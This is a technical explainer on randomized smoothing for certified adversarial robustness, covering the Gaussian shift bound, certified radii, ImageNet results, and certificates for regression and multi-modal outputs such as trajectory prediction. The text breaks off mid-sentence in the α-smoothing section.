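# Randomized smoothing for certified adversarial robustness, and why it fails for multi-modal regression outputs

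## What is a certified prediction, and when does a regression model have several distinct answers?

Randomized smoothing is a technique that makes a trained model's predictions provably stable. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and combines the answers into one. The combined answer changes only gradually as the input changes, so it is possible to prove a limit on the effect of any small alteration, including one chosen by an attacker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Other researchers have since extended the method to regression, where the output is a number or a list of numbers, such as the future positions of a car. Regression outputs are usually combined by averaging, which is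 a problem when a model predicts several distinct outcomes, because the average may not match any of them.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for a model f if x′ lies within a small distance ε of the original x and f(x′) ≠ f(x). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that hardly perceptible changes made deep image classifiers misclassify images, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different images. In a well-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value changes by at most 0.007, about the smallest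 step an 8-bit image can record.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model forms a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect increases with the number of inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes this as the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. Random noise is comparatively harmless because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. With 10,000 inputs, weights of +1 or −1 and ε = 0.01, the attacker moves the sum by 100, whereas changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by about 1.

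A model can therefore tolerate plenty of noise and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to fool it. Training on noisy data is not enough to fix this. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates under attack of 89.4% for an ordinary network, and 86.2% and 90.4% for two networks trained with random noise as large as the attack. Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but adds it when making a prediction and combines many answers.

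In regression, almost any change to the input moves the output a little, so what matters is how far it moves. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested models that forecast where a vehicle will go from its recent path. On recordings from German roundabouts, forecasts from the model Trajectron++ were on average 0.116 m from the vehicle's true positions. When an attack could alter the recorded path by up to 0.25 m, the average error rose to 4.989 m. The average error of a second model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.537 m to 0.655 m on the same recordings, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

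### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

A model can be called robust on two grounds. One is empirical, meaning that people have attacked the model and failed. The most successful empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for damaging perturbations during training and teaches the model to answer correctly on them. Because the search is approximate, the training minimises a lower bound on the worst possible loss, and an attack that nobody tried may do more harm than any used in training (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

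Empirical defences warrant caution because many have later been broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and circumvented six completely and one partly. Most of these had worked by denying the usual attack algorithms a useful search direction, so a better search could still find adversarial perturbations. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried to test them against attacks tailored to the defence. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while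 an attacker has to find only one that does.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images, and 75.28% when a standard suite of attacks may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. But 75.28% is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack could fool it on more images.

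A certificate is the other ground. It is a proven statement about a model's output that holds for every input change up to a given size, whatever algorithm an attacker uses to find the change. For a classifier that answers y on input x, the statement reads

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

For a regressor, a certificate guarantees an answer within a stated tolerance or set, rather than the same answer. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A model may be very hard to attack even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate covers only tiny perturbations.

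The size r in the formula is the certificate's radius. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise measures it as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input's coordinates. For example, moving a recorded position 0.3 m east and 0.4 m north is a change of length 0.5 m. Cohen and colleagues note that for images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel across its full range of 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

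A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which earns a certificate every time and is useless. They also point out that an attacker may have altered an input before it arrives, in which case the certificate can protect the wrong answer. A certified radius measured in Euclidean distance is also unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image, because almost every pixel changes by a large amount. These are reasons not to treat a certificate as complete security, but its mathematical guarantee of stability still holds, and no number of failed attacks can establish that guarantee.

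### The parts of a smoothed model

Proving such a statement directly about a large neural network is very hard. Exact verification is NP-complete for common network types, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by proving a guarantee about a different model.

Randomized smoothing starts from a trained classifier or regressor, called the base model. It adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, to each coordinate of the input. The base model processes many such noisy copies, and a fixed rule, the aggregator, combines the outputs. For classes, the usual aggregator is a majority vote. For numbers, it may be the mean, the median, or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. This whole procedure is the smoothed model, and the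 certificate applies only to it, not to a single run of the base model on the clean input.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and noise with σ = 0.5 on each of them has a typical Euclidean length of about 194, while certified radii are around 1. If an attacker shifts the input by this little, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still largely overlaps the original. The base model therefore gives each kind of answer almost as often as before, and a theorem about shifted Gaussians gives an exact bound on how much those frequencies can change.

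Because this argument assumes nothing about the base model's internals, it works for networks of any size and design. However, it takes more computation, since every prediction requires many runs of the model. These runs give only an estimate of how often each answer occurs, so the certificate holds with a high confidence that the user chooses, such as 99.9%, not with certainty.

### Models that return a distribution

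An ordinary regressor returns one value for each input. This suits questions with one sensible answer, but many forecasting questions have several. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a driving-simulator study by Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, people decided whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming car or wait for it to pass. Two drivers can approach the junction in the same way and decide differently, so a good forecast has to include both outcomes, with a probability for each.

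Models that can do this are stochastic predictors. Their output for a given input is random, so running them repeatedly on the same input gives a distribution of outputs. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, define such a predictor as an ordinary function h_w(x) whose parameter w is drawn at random. In their simple example, h_w(x) = wx, and w lies close to 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. At x = 2, the outputs cluster around 0, 2 and 4.

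Practical stochastic predictors differ in where the randomness enters:

- A normalizing flow draws a random vector from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and passes it through a chain of invertible transformations that bend the simple distribution into a complicated one.
- A variational autoencoder draws a short random code and feeds it to a decoder network, which turns the code into a full prediction.
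- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has fixed values, and each run uses a fresh draw of the weights.
- A Gaussian-mixture policy is a controller, for example for a drone, that outputs the centres and probabilities of several bell curves and then samples an action from the mixture.

A mode here is a separate region of the output space that contains much of the predicted probability. At the junction, one mode contains the trajectories in which the driver turns ahead of the oncoming car, and another contains those in which the driver waits. A prediction with several modes is multi-modal. (The word also often describes systems that combine text, images and sound, which is an unrelated meaning.) A prediction can be uncertain with only one mode. For example, a single wide bell curve can represent uncertainty about how far along the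 road a car will be, and its middle is a reasonable guess. With two modes, the middle may be a place where the car will almost certainly not be.

An attack on a multi-modal predictor can do damage either by displacing a mode, so that the predicted turn follows the wrong path, or by shifting probability from one mode to another. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, describe a driver who intends to turn left but approaches the junction in a way that leads an automated car's predictor to forecast no turn. The dangerous error here is predicting the wrong manoeuvre, so a useful certificate for the junction has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the path.

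### A two-mode example

A reduced version of the junction is enough for working out what smoothing does. Let the output be a single number y, in arbitrary units, with values near −3 standing for "turn" and values near +3 for "wait". When Gaussian noise of level σ is added to the input, the base model's outputs follow a mixture of two Gaussians:

| Mode | Centre | Probability (weight) | Standard deviation |
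|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | −3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wait | +3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The modes are well separated. Nearly all "turn" outputs fall between −3.9 and −2.1 and nearly all "wait" outputs between 2.1 and 3.9, and only about 0.04% of the probability lies between −2 and 2. Calculations with this example use a radius of half the noise level (r/σ = 0.5) unless noted otherwise. If the noise on a recorded position has a standard deviation of 1 m, the certificate must cover every change of up to 0.5 m in total length.

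The mixture of outputs under noise can come from a stochastic predictor, but a regressor that returns a single value for each input can produce the same mixture. This happens if its output jumps near the input in question, so that 40% of the noisy copies land on the side where it returns about −3 and 60% on the side where it returns about +3. Smoothing uses only the collected outputs, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Noise can also merge modes. In the example h_w(x) = wx, input noise of level σ adds a spread of about 2σ to the outputs around 4, and with enough noise they overlap with the neighbouring modes.

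### Comparing two distributions

Judging whether smoothing has preserved a distribution, or how far an attack has moved it, requires a measure of distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A common variant, the 2-Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the smallest average squared distance, which gives long moves more weight.

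For example, suppose the modes have no spread, so the outcome is −3 with probability 0.4 and +3 with probability 0.6. If an attack shifts a probability of 0.1 from "wait" to "turn", the total variation distance is 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is √(0.1 × 36), about 1.9. If instead the probabilities stay the same and both outcomes move by 0.01, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because none of the new outcomes equals an old one, while both Wasserstein distances are only 0.01.

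## How does adding noise make a classifier provably robust?

A smoothed classifier can be certified because shifting Gaussian noise has a limited effect on how often each label appears. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence, which they called PixelDP. They proved its guarantee using differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published statistic. They used PixelDP to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues showed that both radii were smaller than necessary, and derived the largest radius that can be proved from the label frequencies alone.

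### The Gaussian shift bound

Let X = x + ε be a noisy copy of the input x, where ε is Gaussian noise of level σ. An event E is any set of noisy inputs, such as all those the base model labels "cat". Suppose X is in E with probability p. If an attacker changes the input to x + δ, the noisy copy becomes Y = x + δ + ε. We need to find how far below p the probability that Y is in E can be.

The first step is to compare the two distributions point by point. At a point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is

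exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, δ. It is therefore constant on any plane perpendicular to δ and increases in the direction of δ.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that the event that loses the most probability consists of the points where this ratio is smallest. These points count towards p before the shift but contribute little after it. They form a half-space S, which is everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ, the side away from the attack.

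No event with the same probability p before the shift loses more probability than S. If an event E also has probability p before the shift, then the part of E outside S and the part of S outside E are equally probable before the shift. The density ratio is higher everywhere outside S than inside it, so after the shift the part of E outside S is at least as probable as the part of S outside E. E as a whole is therefore also at least as probable as S after the shift.

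It remains to calculate what S keeps. Let t = δᵀ(z − x)/(σ‖δ‖), the position along the attack direction in units of σ. Before the shift, t follows a standard normal distribution. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so S is the set where t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p). The shift moves the mean of t from 0 to ‖δ‖/σ, and the probability of S becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The same argument with a half-space on the opposite side gives the largest possible increase. Longer shifts widen the range, so for every shift of length at most r,

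Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) ≤ P(Y ∈ E) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

This bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates, because only movement along δ matters. In the junction example, with r/σ = 0.5, the probability of "wait" is 0.6 before the shift and must be between about 0.40 and 0.77 after it. The probability of "turn" starts at 0.4 and must end up between about 0.23 and 0.60.

### The certified radius

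Suppose the base model gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and gives every other label with probability at most p_B. After a shift of length r, label A still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and no other label has more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A is certain to win the vote as long as the first number exceeds the second. Since Φ is an increasing function, this condition simplifies to r < R, where

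R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, let p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If an attacker shifts the input by 0.5, label A still has a probability of at least 0.61 and label B has at most 0.39. In the worst case, a shift of 0.64 makes the two probabilities equal.

The radius grows slowly as the vote becomes more one-sided. With σ = 0.5 and only two labels, it is as follows:

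| Probability of the top label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

At the junction, a vote of 0.6 for "wait" and 0.4 for "turn" gives a certified radius of 0.25σ. With σ = 1 m, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.25 m to the recorded path, but not a change of 0.5 m.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R. For any shift longer than R, there is a base model with exactly these probabilities whose smoothed version changes its answer. That model is linear, with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so a smoothed network may be robust well beyond its certified radius. The theorem allows the base model to be random, so it covers a stochastic predictor that outputs labels.

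The theorem requires every noisy copy to count. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined systems that discard some noisy copies, for instance those on which the base model is unsure, and hold the vote among the rest. If such a system discards nine copies in ten and a label wins 90% of the remaining votes, a noisy copy has only a 0.09 probability of being kept and given that label. The shift bound applies to that 0.09, and putting 0.9 into the formula instead can certify a radius within which the label changes. In one of their examples, this shortcut gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Using the probabilities among all copies, including the discarded ones, gives exactly 0.1. The shortcut is safe if the set of inputs that the system keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between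 any two of its points.

### Prediction and certification by sampling

Users can only estimate p_A from samples, so Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for making predictions and another, which takes far more computation, for certifying them.

To predict, the user classifies n noisy copies of the input and tests whether the most common label's lead over the runner-up is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If it is, the procedure returns that label, and otherwise it abstains. The user caps the probability of returning a label other than the smoothed model's true answer, usually at 0.001. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit abstention by pushing an input almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied, because the certificate only rules out a different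 label.

To certify a prediction, the user first runs the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, to find the likely winner. The user then measures how often the model gives that label on a fresh batch, typically of 100,000. Using the first batch for both purposes would favour labels that had won by luck. The measured share can still be too high by chance, so the procedure replaces it with a lower limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the lowest value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a probability above 0.001. The procedure assigns all remaining probability to the runner-up, which reduces the radius formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It abstains if the lower limit is not above one half.

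For example, if 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive label A, the lower limit is about 0.868, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000, the limit rises to 0.897 and the radius to 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if the probability were known to be exactly 0.9.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 0.001^(1/n). This caps the radius at about 1.5σ for 100 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is somewhat lower than necessary, especially for nearly unanimous votes. A randomized version of the bound fails with exactly the chosen probability and gives larger radii from the same votes.

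### Progress on ImageNet

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 16% for PixelDP. They trained the base model on noisy images, because a classifier trained only on clean images labels noisy ones badly.

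The results depended heavily on the noise level. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly but could not certify large radii. With σ = 1.0, it certified 12% of images at radius 3.0, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. More noise enlarges the radius for a given split of the vote but hides the content of the image.

Most of the later gain came from removing the noise before classification. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, a denoiser first estimates the clean image and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base model. Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers and certified only 33% of images at radius 0.5.

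Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% without training anything. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. They chose the stage of the diffusion process whose noise matches σ and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Diffusion models normally take many small steps, but classifiers were more accurate on the single-step images. Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated steps destroy information by adding fresh noise each time. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra steps add variance and lower accuracy on unaltered images.

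Denoising leaves errors in an image that can cause the classifier to mislabel it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjusted the noise for each training image to make the denoised result as confusing as possible to the classifier, then trained the classifier to label it correctly. The classifier reached 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 68% when trained on ordinary denoised images and 62% without either kind of training.

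The 74% comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is roughly nine percentage points. It does not clearly beat the 71.1% from 2022, which came from a larger classifier and 1,000 images. The evidence that the training helps is stronger, because the new method led at all six radii tested, for example by 56% to 49% at radius 1.5.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, removed the need for a separate denoiser by training a network to represent an image the same way at every noise level. The network reached 64.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 noisy copies. In their tests, the 2022 method with a smaller classifier reached 61.0% and took 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000 copies. The gap was larger at radius 1.5, at 40.0% against 28.0%.

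| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 16% | not reported |
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% |
| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33% | 14% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Denoising within the classifier (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Training on the denoiser's worst errors (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% |

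Choosing the noise level σ separately for each input can also help, but the shift bound compares two Gaussians with the same σ, so it fails if an attacker's change to the input also changes σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed model to choose σ and to certify that this choice is stable. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet they report gains of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0. The second model adds about 60% to the computation at prediction time.

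### Objections and replies

Certifying one ImageNet image by sampling took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, which is far too slow for a system that has to react at once, such as an automated car. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on the same graphics processor.

One way to reduce the computation is to stop sampling early. Often the user only needs to know whether an input is robust at one particular radius, and a few noisy copies may be enough to tell. Voráček constructs confidence limits that remain valid however often the user checks them, so sampling can end as soon as the answer is clear. This saves time on easy inputs without weakening the guarantee.

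Methods that save more computation give weaker guarantees. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input in one run, then subtract a safety margin that they set on separate test data. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, and the computation saved makes up for the training after about 100,000 predictions. The margin is reliable only for inputs that resemble the data used to set it, and an attacked input may not resemble that data.

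*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does allow for attacked inputs, but its guarantee is an average. It limits how often the system approves a prediction that an attack has changed, to 5% of future inputs in the ImageNet test. The check runs the model once, while ordinary smoothing runs it 1,950 times, but it approves only 56% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The guarantee also can't establish that any particular prediction is robust, which is a serious loss if one wrong prediction can cause a crash.

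*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports a nearly tenfold speed-up, but the answer depends on how good the approximation is.

Smoothing is poorly suited to attacks that change every pixel by a small amount, such as 8 of 255 brightness steps. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise of any distribution can protect every possible base model against such changes only if its variance in almost every pixel grows in proportion to the number of pixels. As images get larger, the noise eventually hides the picture.

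They also showed that dividing the Euclidean radius by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, is almost the best available way to convert it into a limit on the change in each coordinate. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in every pixel. Covering 8 steps would take a radius of about 12. With 100,000 noisy copies, that requires σ of at least 3.2 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

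Better sampling or training cannot remove this limit as long as the certificate treats the base model as a black box. The limit matters for images, but much less for small inputs. A recorded path of ten positions has 20 coordinates, so a radius of 0.5 m still covers a change of 0.11 m in every coordinate at once.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certified prediction can be stable but wrong, and a certificate can help attackers by showing them a region that contains no successful attack, so they can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. These certificates also don't protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data or steals the model.

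This objection can be partly answered if an attacked input's certified radius is larger than the attacker's change. The original input then lies inside the certified region, so the smoothed model gives both inputs the same label, and if that label is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack. We still cannot tell from the certificate whether an attack took place. This answer also depends on knowing how large a change an attacker can make, and in many real systems nobody knows this.

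### Why a vote suits labels

The label that wins a majority vote is always one that the base model gave to at least one noisy copy, although this is not part of the theorem. At the junction, a vote between "turn" and "wait" returns one of the two, however close the count, and never a mixture. The vote does lose information, because returning "wait" drops a 40% chance of "turn". With continuous outputs, the base model almost never gives two noisy copies exactly the same number, so a simple vote has no repeated answers to count and a different aggregator is needed.

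## How is the guarantee carried over to numerical outputs?

A regressor outputs numbers rather than a label, so its certificate guarantees that the smoothed output stays inside a stated set. This set is an interval when the output is a single number, and usually a box with one interval per coordinate when the output is several numbers, such as the position coordinates of a camera.

Some certificates give the output interval for a chosen radius, while others give the radius for an interval that the user can tolerate. Both use the same shift bound as classification, which applies to the probability of any event, including "the output is at most 3.15".

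### The mean of bounded outputs

The most obvious aggregator is the mean, g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where f is the base model and ε is Gaussian noise. According to Schumann and colleagues, one of the method's main advantages is that the base model needs no retraining.

Suppose every output lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The rescaled output (f − l)/(u − l) then lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that a biased coin lands heads. "Heads" is an event with overall probability (g(x) − l)/(u − l), so the shift bound applies to it. Writing η for Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)), the result for every change δ of length at most r is

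l + (u − l)Φ(η − r/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)Φ(η + r/σ).

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) states this interval and explains why it is usually too wide for regression. The width depends on the limits l and u, even if the outputs never come near them. Suppose the mean is 3 and r/σ = 0.5. With limits of −10 and 10, the certified interval runs from −0.9 to 6.2. With limits of −100 and 100, the interval for the same model would run from −35.6 to 40.9.

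The interval also depends on where the mean lies. With limits of −10 and 10, it is 7.7 wide for a mean of 0 but 2.2 for a mean of 9. For a system that locates objects in photographs, this gives weaker guarantees in the middle of the image than at the edges, which an attacker could exploit. The formula uses nothing about the outputs except their mean, so a model whose outputs all lie close to 3 gets the same interval as one whose outputs are widely scattered but have the same mean.

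### The median

Chiang and colleagues replaced the mean with the median, which extreme outputs barely affect. Their certificate uses quantiles, where the q-quantile is the value that an output falls at or below with probability q. The median is the 0.5-quantile.

Let b be the Φ(r/σ)-quantile of the outputs on the unaltered input, so that an output is at most b with probability Φ(r/σ). After a shift of length r, the shift bound guarantees that this probability is still at least Φ(r/σ − r/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2, so the new median is at most b. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit. For every change of length at most r, the median therefore stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original outputs.

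With r/σ = 0.5, these are the 30.9% and 69.1% quantiles. In the junction example, the "wait" mode on its own is a Gaussian centred at 3 with standard deviation 0.3. Its quantiles lie 0.5 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the certified interval is 2.85 to 3.15. The limits l and u no longer affect the interval, and its width now depends on the spread of the outputs. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the interval would shrink to 2.95 to 3.05.

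The true quantiles are unknown, so the user estimates them from n noisy runs. The procedure sorts the outputs and moves outwards from the estimated quantile to one that lies beyond the true quantile with the required confidence. The number of outputs below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution, so this step needs no assumption about the shape of the output distribution.

### Certifying an object detector

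Chiang and colleagues tested the median on object detectors, which return a list of labeled rectangular boxes around the objects in a photograph. The length and order of this list change with the noise. If the third entry is a dog in one run and a car in the next, the median of the third entry's coordinates is meaningless. They therefore sorted the boxes by position, kept separate lists for each label and each cell of a three-by-three grid, and filled the empty places with a dummy value. They also removed noise from each image before detection. They treat the label as an extra coordinate and consider it certified only if its lower and upper limits are equal.

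The main test ran the YOLOv3 detector on 5,000 images, with σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. At this ratio of radius to noise, the certificate uses the 7.5% and 92.5% quantiles, which would be about the 150th value from either end. For 99.999% confidence, the limits move out to about the 100th value. A detection counts as certified if the worst box within the limits overlaps the true one well enough.

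The score, average precision, penalises both missed objects and false detections. YOLOv3 scored 48.66% without smoothing and 32.04% with it, but its guaranteed score under attack was only 4.18%. Without noise removal, the smoothed score fell to 9.49% and the guaranteed score to 0.44%.

This was the first certified defence for object detectors, but the guaranteed score is far too low for practical use. The smoothed detector may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. An attack designed for detectors reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. But the attack estimated its search direction from only five noisy copies at each step, so a more careful one might do more damage.

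### RS-Reg and guarantees with a probability

In *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024), the user sets an accepted region for each output coordinate, such as "within 5 m of the correct position", and a probability P, such as 0.8. The model is certified at radius r if, for every input within distance r of the original, each coordinate falls in its accepted region with probability at least P. The probability comes from the noise in the model itself, so the certificate permits occasional outputs outside these regions.

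A single run of the base model on one noisy copy already has a guarantee of this kind. If its output is acceptable with probability p_A on the unaltered input, the shift bound leaves a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) after an attack. This is at least P as long as

r ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

For example, p_A = 0.95 and P = 0.8 give a radius of 0.80σ. With P = 0.5, the formula is the same as for a classifier with two labels, "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

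When the output has several coordinates, the certified radius is the smallest of the individual radii. The definition still treats the coordinates separately, which matters if the user needs all of them to be right at once. If each of two coordinates is acceptable with probability 0.8, the probability that both are acceptable may be only 0.6.

Averaging many runs should improve on a single run. As the number of runs grows, the average converges to the expected output, so if the expected output is acceptable, the average almost certainly is too. But the user cannot determine from this convergence alone how large an attack can be before the expected output leaves the accepted region.

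A single outlier can also move the mean by any amount. If 29 of 30 runs return 3 and one returns 3,000, the mean is 102.9. Since p_A measures only how often outputs are acceptable, a certificate based on it has to allow for unacceptable outputs of any size.

RS-Reg deals with this by assuming that the outputs are bounded, as in the interval for the mean. Suppose a camera coordinate always lies between −15 m and 85 m, and the user accepts anything within 5 m of 35 m. In the worst case, every unacceptable output is at 85 m. If the acceptable outputs average 35 m, the overall mean then stays in the accepted region only if at most 10% of outputs are unacceptable. The theorem assumes that the acceptable outputs average close to the base model's answer, and it holds only in the limit of infinitely many runs.

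A variant called the discounted certificate removes both conditions by widening the accepted region for the smoothed output. With a discount factor of 2, the tolerance in the camera example grows from 5 m to 15 m. The mean then stays within the wider region even if 22% of the outputs are unacceptable and all the acceptable ones lie at the edge of the original region. The certified radius is larger, but the user has to accept errors up to three times as large.

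Rekavandi and colleagues first tested RS-Reg at 25 points on a simple function of two variables with steep slopes, using P = 0.8 and 10,000 noisy runs. Averaging gave only slightly larger radii than a single run, and the discounted certificate gave larger radii still. In 20 trials at each point, the smoothed model stayed in the accepted region more often than the certificate required.

They then tested DSAC*, a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph. They used 120 images of one outdoor scene, with a tolerance of 5 m, a discount factor of 2 and an average over 10 noisy copies. They measured the certified median error, which adds a 1.5 m penalty to an image's error at any radius beyond its certificate. Averaging reduced the position error compared with the base model, but its certified radii were smaller than those of a single noisy run, mainly because the limits on the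 output were wide, from −15 m to 85 m.

### α-smoothing

α-smoothing removes the outliers before averaging, so it needs no limits on the output. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, sort the n outputs in each coordinate, discard the k lowest and the k highest, and average the remaining n − 2k. Here k is αn, rounded to a whole number. With α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

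The guarantee comes from counting. If at most k outputs fall outside the accepted interval, then even if all of them lie on the same side, trimming removes every one. The remaining outputs are all inside the interval, and so is their average. If a single run falls inside with probability at least q, and the runs are independent, the smoothed output is inside with probability at least

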